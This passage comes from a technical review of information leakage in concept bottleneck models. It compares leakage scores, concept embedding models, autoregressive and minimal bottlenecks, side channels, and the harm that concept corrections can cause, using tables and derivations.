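| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

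Both 3dshapes models look perfect. But given the true concepts, the second one gets only about a third of the images right.

Their other target is the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. For each pair of concepts, a small network learns to predict the true concept $j$ from the model's score for concept $i$. The AUCs of these networks form a table $\pi(\hat c, c)$. A second table $\pi(c,c)$ contains the AUCs of networks that start from the true label for $i$ instead. For $k$ concepts,

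$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c,c) \big\rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two AUCs normally differ by at most 0.5, so the OIS lies between 0 and 1.

Parisini and colleagues object that the OIS ignores the class, which they consider the main destination of leaked information. The OIS was also well above zero for hard models, about as high as for some models that leaked heavily. It depends on the random training of many small networks, and repeated measurements of the same model varied too much for the OIS to reliably distinguish the two models in a pair. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs and stayed near zero for hard models.

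For a broader test, they trained 60 or 70 soft models on each of six datasets, with values of $\lambda$ from very low to high, and correlated each measure with the intervention score:

| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signs, weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three signs, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
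| 3dshapes, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL outperformed the OIS on all six datasets, though only by a small margin on 3dshapes. The paper states that both new scores systematically outperform the OIS, but the OIS was slightly ahead of ICL on three of the datasets. The paper also calls the CTL correlations significant on all datasets, but the correlation of 0.54 has a p-value of 0.059.

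The test was fairly easy because lowering $\lambda$ both raises leakage and makes a model respond worse to true concepts. Any reasonable measure of leakage should therefore correlate with the intervention score across such a wide range of $\lambda$. Even so, CTL accounts for only 29 to 71 percent of the variation in that score. All the data were also artificial.

The OIS also did better in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which measured leaked information directly in several kinds of model on five datasets, including the birds. The OIS ranked the models in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. It seems noisy for choosing between two similar models but usable for comparing different designs.

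### Conditions that increase leakage

Parisini and colleagues then used their scores to look for causes of leakage. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but never to zero, and the lowest leakage was higher for logits than for probabilities. At very high values of $\lambda$, leakage rose again on 3dshapes. On the three signs, with $\lambda$ at 10 or more, only three of five training runs reached a class accuracy above 90 percent.

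Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Using a linear label predictor for a class that depends nonlinearly on the concepts increased it in seven of nine. The concept list is complete in the second case, but the label predictor cannot do the necessary calculation, so the encoder does part of it and stores the result in the scores.

This second cause also explains most of the accuracy advantage of soft scores over hard ones. With an unsuitable linear predictor, soft models reached 99.8 percent class accuracy on 3dshapes and hard models reached 85.4 percent. With a suitable predictor and a complete concept list, both reached 100 percent.

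Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts before building a bottleneck. If even the most flexible predictor does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete. If no further concept labels are available, they consider the task unsuited to concept models. Espinosa Zarlenga rejects this conclusion in a 2026 defence of leakage.

### Concept embedding models

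If logits leak more than probabilities because they can hold more information, one would expect a whole list of numbers per concept to leak even more. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, work with such lists. For each concept $i$, the encoder produces one list $u_i$ for "present" and another $v_i$ for "absent". It computes a probability $\hat c_i$ from the two and mixes them accordingly:

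$$m_i = v_i + \hat c_i\,(u_i - v_i)$$

The label predictor receives the mixed lists of all concepts. A person intervenes by setting $\hat c_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of that concept's two lists. To prepare the model for this, the training program replaces each probability by its true label with probability $p_{\text{int}}$.

Both lists depend on the image, and the concept loss applies only to the probability. Suppose each list for "black throat" has two numbers. For an oriole, the lists are (2, 0.9) if the concept is present and (−2, 0.9) if it is absent. For another species, they are (2, −0.9) and (−2, −0.9). With a probability of 0.8, the oriole's mixed list is (1.2, 0.9). Correcting the probability to 1 changes it to (2, 0.9). The first number changes as it should, but the second still identifies the species.

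Parisini and colleagues trained CEMs that represent each concept as a list of 16 numbers, using their three kinds of artificial data and several values of $\lambda$ and $p_{\text{int}}$. At every setting, the lists for the first concept formed finer groups that followed the class, rather than the two uniform clusters expected if the lists described only whether the concept was present. The amount of class information in the lists rose and fell with class accuracy, but concept accuracy did not.

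Stronger concept supervision did not reduce the leakage in the lists. As $\lambda$ and $p_{\text{int}}$ rose, the lists became more informative about their own concepts but also about the other concepts, even though the concepts were nearly unrelated in the data. Leakage in the probabilities fell at the same time, so someone who checked only the probabilities would have thought the model was improving. The intervention score can also miss this leakage, because it can be zero for a CEM that leaks heavily, as with the lists for the black throat.

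This is good evidence that CEMs leak, but it does not show how much more they leak than ordinary bottlenecks. Estimates of mutual information become biased as the number of dimensions grows, so Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the value for a true concept the way CTL does. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* compared the two designs with a single measure. CEMs retained clearly more information about properties missing from the concept list on two of five datasets, and about the same amount or slightly less on the other three.

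Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, grouped the encoder's filters, the units that respond to visual patterns, by how similarly they respond. They then measured what share of a concept's relevant filters fell into one group. On the birds, the share was 0.41 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.17 for a CEM, although the CEM was slightly more accurate on both concepts and species. These figures come from one training run per model. On faces, the CEM had the slightly higher share.

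### Hard concepts predicted one after another

The most direct remedy is to round the scores. Havasi and colleagues attribute hard models' lower accuracy to two faults that can be fixed separately. The concept list may be incomplete, and the encoder predicts each concept independently of the others.

For the second fault, they make the encoder autoregressive, so that it predicts each concept from the image and the concepts before it:

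$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

For example, a blurred image might show an animal that has either fur or scales, with equal probability. An ordinary encoder gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If the model independently draws a 0 or 1 for each concept from these probabilities, about a quarter of the draws have both fur and scales, and about a quarter have neither. The autoregressive encoder draws "fur" first, then gives "scales" a probability of 0 if the animal has fur and 1 if it doesn't. The model draws 200 complete concept lists this way and averages the resulting class predictions.

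Corrections can also affect concepts earlier in the order. If a person enters "scales", the model still draws "fur" half of the time, but it weights each draw by the probability that scales would have followed, so the draws with fur get a weight of zero.

Havasi and colleagues tested this on hospital records and on the birds. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 for 17,289 patients, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever" that they derived from vital signs. In this table, the concepts count as right only if all of them are right. The training times are the published time for one pass through the data multiplied by the number of passes.

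| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: class | Birds: concepts | Birds: class | Birds: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% | 0.9 h |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% | 0.9 h |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% | 0.9 h |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 h |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4.6 h |

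The autoregressive model nearly matched the best soft model on the bird dataset and beat every soft model on the hospital records. It also improved most when Havasi and colleagues corrected its concepts, while the sequential and joint soft models got worse.

The large gains in concept accuracy on the bird data are less convincing. Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but the independent soft model and the plain hard model train their encoders with the same concept loss and without class labels. The 20-point gap between them must have another cause, possibly that the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

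Much of the further rise to 81.4 percent probably comes from the species lists, because after a few concepts the encoder can often infer the species and, from that, the remaining concepts. It got all the concepts right almost exactly as often as it got the species right.

For incomplete lists, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of binary units without labels, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. A small extra network predicts these units from the named concepts alone. With its help, the model can make a second prediction that uses only what the named concepts contain. Comparing the two predictions gives an estimate of how complete the list is:

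$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

In the three-sign task without $z$, the two named signs provide 0.5 bits about the class and the full input provides 1 bit, so $C$ is 0.5.

To test the side channel, they trained models on only some of the concepts. With the side channel, the hard models were about as accurate as soft joint ones. Corrections still worked, though less well on the bird data when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. The main drawback was time, as training on the hospital records took about 2.6 hours, compared with 8 minutes for a soft model.

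Havasi and colleagues did not measure leaked information directly. In their model, the named concepts pass on only zeros and ones, while a side channel of unnamed units carries any other information needed to predict the class. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can rely so heavily on such a channel that it becomes an ordinary black box.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Marconato and colleagues attribute leakage to a difference between training and test images, so they propose refusing to classify images unlike those in the training set. Their GlanceNets contain a second network, the decoder, which reconstructs the image from the concept scores and some additional unnamed units. The model also learns typical scores for each training class. It rejects an image if the reconstruction is too poor or if the image's scores are too far from those typical of every class. Marconato and colleagues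 set the limits so that 95 percent of the training images pass.

In the GlanceNet digit test, with an encoder trained only on fours and fives, leakage was about 28 percent for an ordinary bottleneck and about 2 percent for the GlanceNet. The GlanceNet rejected about 85 percent of the test images and gave each of them a random label. Without this step, its leakage was about 30 percent, no lower than the ordinary bottleneck's. If the 15 percent of images that passed had leaked at that 30 percent rate, the overall figure would have been between 4 and 5 percent, so random labels account for nearly all of the improvement.

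The second test used dSprites. The encoder learned shape, size and rotation from images in which position hardly varied, and the class then depended on position. Leakage was 80 percent for the ordinary bottleneck and 98 percent for a GlanceNet without rejection. With rejection, leakage was negligible because the model rejected almost every test image.

Refusing is sensible when a radiology model receives a photograph of a bird, but it doesn't reduce leakage on familiar images, such as the leakage in the original parity test.

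GlanceNets do have an advantage on familiar images, in what Marconato and colleagues call alignment. A unit is aligned if it depends on a single property and its value only rises or only falls as that property increases. GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons, and had comparable class accuracy in 14. The comparisons used dSprites, robot-arm images and celebrity faces, with concept labels for between 1 and 100 percent of the training images.

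### A fixed value for each concept

An ordinary concept loss requires a unit to contain its concept but does not penalise anything else the unit contains. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* adds that penalty and calls the result a minimal concept bottleneck model. Once the true concept $c_j$ is known, the unit $z_j$ should provide no further information about the image $x$, meaning that $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$ should be zero.

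Let $D(p\,\|\,q)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ when one draws values from $p$. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The unwanted information is the average divergence between the unit's distribution for one image, $p(z_j \mid x)$, and its distribution over all images with the same concept label, $p(z_j \mid c_j)$. The second distribution is hard to compute, so the method replaces it with a simple one, $q(z_j \mid c_j)$, chosen in advance:

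$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(z_j \mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j))\big]$$

The last term is never negative, so leaving it out gives an upper limit on the leaked information. Training can reduce that limit.

Next, the encoder adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to its output $g_j(x)$, so $p(z_j \mid x)$ is a normal distribution centred on $g_j(x)$. The chosen distribution $q$ is also normal, has the same variance, and is centred on a target $t_j$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Both distributions have the same constant factor, which cancels in the ratio and leaves

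$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(z_j - t_j)^2 - (z_j - g_j(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The average squared distance of $z_j$ from its own centre is $\sigma^2$, and from the target it is $\sigma^2 + (g_j(x) - t_j)^2$. The variances cancel:

$$D = \frac{(g_j(x) - t_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The penalty is therefore the squared error between the encoder's output and a fixed value for the concept. Training adds it to the usual joint loss with a weight $\gamma$. With $\sigma = 1$, if every output is 0.4 away from its target, a unit carries at most 0.08 nats (0.12 bits) of extra information. This limit depends on the noise, because without it a sufficiently precise label predictor could identify the species from deviations of a thousandth.

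To measure leakage, the paper leaves some properties off the concept list. It trains one network to predict an omitted property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from those concepts and the model's units. The leakage is the share of uncertainty about the property that the units remove. In MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, the class is the object's shape and the omitted property is its horizontal position. AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

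| Data | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: CEM | Leakage: minimal, low $\gamma$ | Leakage: minimal, high $\gamma$ | Class accuracy: ordinary | Class accuracy: minimal, low $\gamma$ | Class accuracy: minimal, high $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 43.2% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 27.2% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
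| Birds | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the artificial images, a high $\gamma$ removed all of the leak, and class accuracy fell to roughly the level that the named concepts alone can support. The paper argues that this drop is not a failure, because the lost accuracy came from information outside the concepts. On CIFAR-10, however, about 95 percent of the leak remained even at high $\gamma$.

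The low-$\gamma$ model on 3dshapes also shows a weakness of the measure. Its measured leakage was only 2.5 percent, yet it classified every image correctly, and the named concepts alone allow an accuracy of only about 30 percent. Its units must therefore have encoded the class itself. The measure missed this because it tests for the omitted wall and floor colours, and a unit can encode the object's shape without revealing much about either.

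Minimal models succeed most clearly at removing information about properties that are irrelevant to the class, such as the viewing angle in 3dshapes. The units of an ordinary bottleneck reduced the uncertainty about this angle by 20.6 percent, and those of a CEM by 40.9 percent. The units of minimal models did not reduce it at any $\gamma$. An encoder doesn't need the viewing angle to minimize the class loss, but some information about it apparently passes through unless a penalty removes it.

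At high $\gamma$, concept accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 95.8 percent on the birds and stayed at 84.8 percent on CIFAR-10. The method adds only about eight parameters per concept. However, the designer has to choose $\gamma$ without being able to measure the leak, because nobody has labels for the properties missing from a real concept list. The paper suggests using the OIS to guide this choice.

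### A leakage score as a training target

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) add the leakage score to the loss by penalising the squared difference between the two terms of the CTL. Their model takes both an image and a text as input. They also replace the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class, in case an overly simple predictor causes leakage.

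On news articles with pictures, the penalty reduced the CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.2 to 98.0 percent. On 15 bird species, the full model reached 79.3 percent accuracy with the smaller of two base networks, compared with 66.2 percent for independent training and 91.3 percent without a bottleneck. Its CTL was slightly lower than with independent training (0.026 against 0.032), but with the larger network it was higher (0.045 against 0.025). The bird task was easier than usual because the texts were descriptions generated from the birds' attributes.

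A low CTL is weaker evidence of low leakage when the model was trained to reduce it. The penalty is computed for one concept at a time, so it can miss two scores that contain nothing about the class separately but determine it together. However, in a separate check on the news articles, Moreau and colleagues replaced more and more of each model's scores with the reference values, and only their model kept improving.

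### Whether hard scores can leak

Parisini and colleagues write that hard, independently trained bottlenecks by definition cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded from their experiments with random hyperplanes that even hard concepts can encode more than the designer intends. These claims are compatible because the two groups compare the scores with different things.

CTL compares a score with its true label. The hard inputs in the hyperplane test were the true labels, so their CTL is zero. Mahinpei and colleagues were concerned that these labels predict the class at all, even though they are meaningless. A CTL of zero therefore does not show whether the concept list makes sense.

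Even in the narrower sense, "by definition" is true only if the encoder makes no mistakes. Suppose a concept is present in half of the images of each of two equally common classes, so its true concept label contains no information about the class. If the encoder's mistakes make it report the concept in 60 percent of the images of one class and 40 percent of the other, the rounded score contains 0.03 bits about the class. Independent training doesn't prevent this leakage, but the label predictor can't learn to exploit it because it trains only on true concept labels.

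Measured leakage also depends on where in the model it is measured. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, autoregressive hard models leaked as much on MPI3D as ordinary bottlenecks (28.2 against 28.1 percent) when the paper examined their units before rounding. After rounding, the label predictor classified only 24.2 percent of the images correctly, about as many as the named concepts allow. The unrounded scores that a user reads in such a model therefore contain extra information, but the prediction does not depend on it.

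## Correcting concepts when the concept list is incomplete

A model that passes on only the listed concepts loses accuracy when the list is incomplete, and Parisini and colleagues consider concept models unsuited to such tasks unless someone supplies the missing labels. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that incomplete lists are normal because labels are expensive and nobody can name in advance every concept a task will need. In this view, a useful concept model needs some leakage, which can be harmless as long as people can still correct the concepts.

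The title of this defence of leakage begins with *Position*, the conference's label for papers that argue for a view. Its experiments are mainly illustrations, but they raise the practical question of what happens to the prediction when someone corrects a concept score in a model that also uses other information.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. The definition is easiest to follow for a model with a side channel, such as the spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues added in the three-sign task. In such a model, the label predictor receives the concept scores $\hat c$ and the outputs $r$ of some unlabelled units. Correcting a concept replaces its score and leaves $r$ unchanged.

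Sufficiency requires the side channel to contain everything that the image reveals about the class and the true concepts do not:

$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

Localisation requires that whatever a concept reveals about the class is in that concept's own score, where a correction can change it:

$$I(y; \hat c_i \mid r, \hat c_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$$

Here $c_{-i}$ stands for all concepts except $i$. The right-hand side is the information that the true concept $i$ adds to the other true concepts. The left-hand side is the information that the score for concept $i$ adds to the other scores and the side channel.

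In the three-sign task, the class is "yes" if at least two of three signs are positive, and the concept list contains only two of them. The input reveals 0.5 bits about the class beyond the two listed signs, and each listed sign adds 0.31 bits to the other. With perfect concept scores, three possible side channels compare as follows:

| Content of the side channel | Sufficiency (target 0.5) | Localisation (target 0.31) |
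|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.31 |
| The class | 0.5 | 0 |
| The missing sign | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A side channel that copies the class is sufficient, but it lets the label predictor ignore the listed signs, so correcting them may have no effect. The localisation value of 0 reflects this problem.

A designer would want the side channel in the last row, but it also misses the localisation target, because a listed sign matters more once the missing one is known. Taken literally, even a perfect side channel fails the condition whenever the missing concept changes how much the listed ones matter, so the "≈" has to be read as a loose approximation.

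### A loss with every concept corrected

To make the side channel sufficient, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss. It is the class loss that results when the true labels replace all the concept scores:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \sum_i L_Y\big(h(c_i, r(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

For a given side channel, the lowest average loss that any label predictor can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the class:

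$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c)$$

The data determine $H(y \mid c)$, so training can lower this minimum only by raising $I(y; r \mid c)$, the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum. In a model without a side channel, $L_{\text{int}}$ is the loss that independent training uses for its label predictor. The extra term lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by only 10 percent.

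But $L_{\text{int}}$ does not enforce localisation, because it is just as small when the side channel copies the class as when it contains only the missing sign. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to emerge anyway because training tends to find simple solutions. The label predictor receives the true concepts in $L_{\text{int}}$, so the encoder only has to learn what they lack, which should be easier than encoding the concepts again elsewhere.

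One experiment partly supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary bird classifier, picked 22 units in its next-to-last layer, and overwrote them with true concept labels when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. No other loss trained these units to match the labels. They still learned to predict their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the classification. Units trained directly on the same concepts reach about 0.94, so the tendency toward simple solutions helps but doesn't replace concept training.

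### 22 concepts and 500 other units

The main experiment uses the bird dataset with 7 of its 28 attribute groups, chosen at random, which leaves 22 concepts. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), the accuracy of an ordinary, jointly trained bottleneck model fell from 71.0 percent with all 112 concepts to 56.5 percent with a quarter of them.

Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, with a jointly trained model with 500 side units. Both have a linear label predictor. The last column shows, for each species, how many of the five largest weights a model shares with the independent bottleneck.

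| Model | Species right | Mean concept AUC | Shared top-five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no side channel | 47.6% | 0.939 | 4.45 (second training run) |
| 500 side units, with $L_{\text{int}}$ | 73.3% | 0.937 | 4.31 |
| 500 side units, without $L_{\text{int}}$ | | | 2.01 |

With $L_{\text{int}}$, the model with the side channel was 26 percentage points more accurate, and its concept scores were almost as good. The five largest weights for a species were mostly on the same concepts as in the independent model, although the label predictor had 522 inputs instead of 22. The overlap was similar when more than five weights were compared.

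Corrections also worked, and after several of them the model was more accurate than the independent bottleneck with all 22 concepts corrected. Corrections had little effect on the same design without $L_{\text{int}}$ or on a jointly trained bottleneck that passes on logits. With the complete list of 112 concepts, corrections had some effect on both models, so the incomplete list was part of the problem.

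Espinosa Zarlenga found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with automatically labelled concepts, on animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, and on photographs of 717 kinds of scene. The scene dataset has only about 20 photographs per class, so some models were trained with three quarters of the side units switched off at random to keep them from memorising the photographs.

The results on animals also show why the extra information needs to be kept separate from the concept scores. Before any corrections, a jointly trained bottleneck with $L_{\text{int}}$ but no side channel was more accurate than the independent one. Its accuracy fell as corrections were applied, presumably because each correction overwrote a score that also held the extra information.

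As in Koh and colleagues' experiments, the corrected values for the birds came from the species lists, which made the corrections easier than real ones would be.

### Whether the leaky model is less interpretable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the usual measures give no reason to call the model with the side channel less interpretable. Its concepts are about as accurate, it responds better to corrections, and its label predictor weighs the concepts in much the same way. Critics who still call it less interpretable should offer a testable definition of interpretability.

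The weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because the five largest reveal little about the other 517 inputs, including the 500 side units that supply the added accuracy. Many small contributions can add up to more than a few large ones. If five concepts each add 2 to the sum for a species, they contribute 10 in total, while 500 side units that each add 0.05 contribute 25.

The size of a side unit's weight is also arbitrary because an unlabelled unit has no fixed scale, whereas concept scores lie between 0 and 1. Doubling the unit's output and halving its weights changes no prediction but moves the unit down the ranking. Comparing the products of weight and output, as in the oriole table, would be fairer. The side channel could in principle classify the birds with almost no help from the concepts, since an ordinary network without concepts reached 71.4 percent in the 2025 experiments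 on the reduced bird task.

By one testable definition, concept scores explain a prediction if a user can recompute the prediction from them, which is close to what Kumar and Ahuja mean by faithfulness. A user can always do this when the model has no side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that even models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions when the concept list is incomplete, but this objection confuses the prediction with the true class.

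Suppose two species match on all 22 concepts. A model without a side channel, given correct scores, assigns both to the same species and is wrong about one of them, but the scores and weights still fully explain the wrong answer. A model with a side channel may tell the two species apart, but it shows the user the same concepts for both, so the explanation doesn't account for the different predictions.

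The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much remains unexplained. The model with the side channel is wrong about 26.7 percent of the photographs, so a rule that used only the 22 scores and matched the model's predictions on 80 percent of photographs would be right on at least 53.3 percent. If 47.6 percent is about the best that such a rule can do, it can reproduce at most about 74 percent of the model's predictions.

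Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful. Experts also explain their judgements partially, and a model without leakage gives at best the same partial account of the class, with much lower accuracy. This is a good argument for using such a model when accuracy matters most, but the user needs to know how partial each explanation is. In the three-sign task, if the two listed signs agree, they determine the class and the explanation is complete. If they differ, the side channel alone determines the class. A list of concept scores doesn't show how much the side channel contributed, although this would be easy to compute and display with a linear label predictor.

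### A correction that makes a right answer wrong

The defence of leakage also depends on corrections being safe, which Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. The team included Espinosa Zarlenga, who has defended leakage, and Christopher Banerji, a leading critic of it who helped to develop the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues.

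They define the harm of correcting a set $S$ of concepts as the change in the average class loss:

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

$R_S$ is the loss after the correction and $R_\varnothing$ the loss without any. A positive value means that correct information made the predictions worse.

This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical model where the class is 1 for orioles and 0 for other birds, and the only concept is "black throat". A side unit stores the exclusive or (XOR) of the class and the predicted concept, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are equal. The label predictor then recovers the class by taking the XOR of the concept score and the side unit.

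| True class | True concept | Predicted concept | Side unit | Prediction | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before correction, the model labels every bird correctly. In the second and fourth rows, the encoder gets the throat wrong, and correcting it makes the label wrong. If the encoder is wrong about 10 percent of throats, correcting them all lowers accuracy from 100 to 90 percent. Ordinary joint training does not prevent this, because the label predictor never receives a corrected score during training.

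Verghese and colleagues use the same device to prove that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee safe corrections. In their construction, a concept $c$ and a missing factor $u$ are independent coin flips, and the model has to predict the number $y = c + bu$, with $b$ greater than 1. The encoder gets $c$ wrong with probability $p$. The side unit stores $r = \hat c \oplus u$, where $\oplus$ means XOR, and the label predictor computes

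$$h(\hat c, r) = \hat c + b\,(\hat c \oplus r)$$

Take $b = 10$ and $c = u = 1$, so that $y = 11$. If the encoder wrongly outputs 0, the side unit stores 1 and the prediction is 10, which is off by 1. Correcting the concept to 1 changes the XOR to 0 and the prediction to 1, which is off by 10.

Localisation holds exactly in this example. Sufficiency falls short by the entropy of an event with probability $p$, or 0.08 bits if $p$ is 0.01. Correcting the concept raises the average squared error from $p$ to $b^2p$, here from 0.01 to 1, and this error has no upper limit because $b$ can be any size.

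The theorem is less damaging than "arbitrarily harmful" suggests. A larger $b$ also increases the variance of $y$, and the added error is always less than a fraction $4p$ of that variance, or about 4 percent in the example. Espinosa Zarlenga had also conceded that benign leakage alone does not ensure useful corrections, because they also depend on the label predictor. $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise this label predictor heavily, since its error with the concept corrected is 100 times its ordinary error. The proof therefore doesn't settle how safe corrections are in a model trained with $L_{\text{int}}$.

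### Correcting only some of the concepts

$L_{\text{int}}$ covers only the case in which a person corrects all the concepts. With dozens of concepts, most people will correct only a few, and the XOR model shows why that can be worse than correcting them all. Suppose there are two concepts, and the encoder gets either both right or both wrong. The side unit stores the XOR of the class and both scores, and the label predictor recovers the class by taking the XOR of the side unit and both scores. If someone corrects both wrong scores, the two changes cancel and the prediction stays right. If they correct only one, the prediction becomes wrong, but $L_{\text{int}}$ is still zero because it doesn't cover partial corrections.

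Verghese and colleagues therefore add a loss for single steps. Let $\ell_S(x)$ be the class loss for an image after correcting the concepts in $S$, and let $i$ be the next concept to correct:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - \ell_S(x)\big)\big]$$

A step adds to this loss only if it makes the prediction worse. There are too many possible steps to check them all, so training draws five at random for each batch of images. Only the side channel and the label predictor learn from $L_{\text{mono}}$, because the concept encoder might otherwise lower the loss by changing its concept scores.

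For the birds, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes each. The lists varied in how well they predict the species. For each list, they trained three models with 32 side units on features from a frozen CLIP network. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss on the test photographs was higher at any intermediate point than it was without corrections.

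| Training | Harm with all 50 corrected | Largest harm with some corrected | Harmful paths | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 0.0198 | | | 77.9% |
| $L_{\text{int}}$ | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ | | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting every concept no longer caused harm, but 91.2 percent of the paths still passed through a harmful point. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced this share to 51.4 percent and cut the largest harm by more than 90 percent, with almost no change in accuracy.

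The harm was small, however. A loss increase of 0.0054 corresponds to a drop in the probability of the right species from, say, 0.500 to 0.497. A path counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than a hundred-millionth, so the 91.2 percent measures only how common harm is, not its size. But these losses are averages over all test photographs, and the average increase can be small even when a correction does serious damage on a few photographs, as in the XOR model.

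The benefit was even smaller than the harm. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts improved the average loss by only 0.0019, which suggests that the model made little use of the concepts. A model that did not use its concepts at all would have no harmful paths, and its $L_{\text{mono}}$ would be zero. Users should therefore check that corrections help, as well as that they do little harm.

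Espinosa Zarlenga's bird models gained much more from corrections, probably in part because the corrected values came from the species lists. Verghese and colleagues used the online workers' marks for each photograph, which are noisier and contain less information about the species, so some corrections must have replaced a good score with a worker's mistake. The team also corrected single attributes in random order instead of whole groups, so a model could temporarily receive values describing a throat as both black and white. They acknowledge that such implausible combinations may cause some of the harm.

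$L_{\text{int}}$ also made the concept scores less accurate in this experiment. Their mean squared error rose from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ lowered it only to 0.146.

Verghese and colleagues tested correction more completely on simulated data, where the class depended on five known concepts and between 2 and 15 unknown ones. With only five known concepts, they could test all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84 percent of the paths were harmful. $L_{\text{int}}$ again made full correction safe but not partial correction, while $L_{\text{mono}}$ alone was less effective at preventing harm from full correction. When the unknown concepts had more influence on the class, harmful paths became more common and full correction did more harm. Less complete concept lists for the bird data also led to more harm. Corrections are therefore riskiest when the concept list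 leaves out a lot, which is also when a model most needs a side channel.

### Corrections on noisy images

People have most reason to correct a model when it receives an unusual image, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. In an ordinary bottleneck, each correction replaces a concept's score with a fixed value, so once someone has corrected every concept, the noise can no longer affect the prediction. Corrections don't change a side channel's values, however, and the noise may have pushed those far outside the range the label predictor was trained on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

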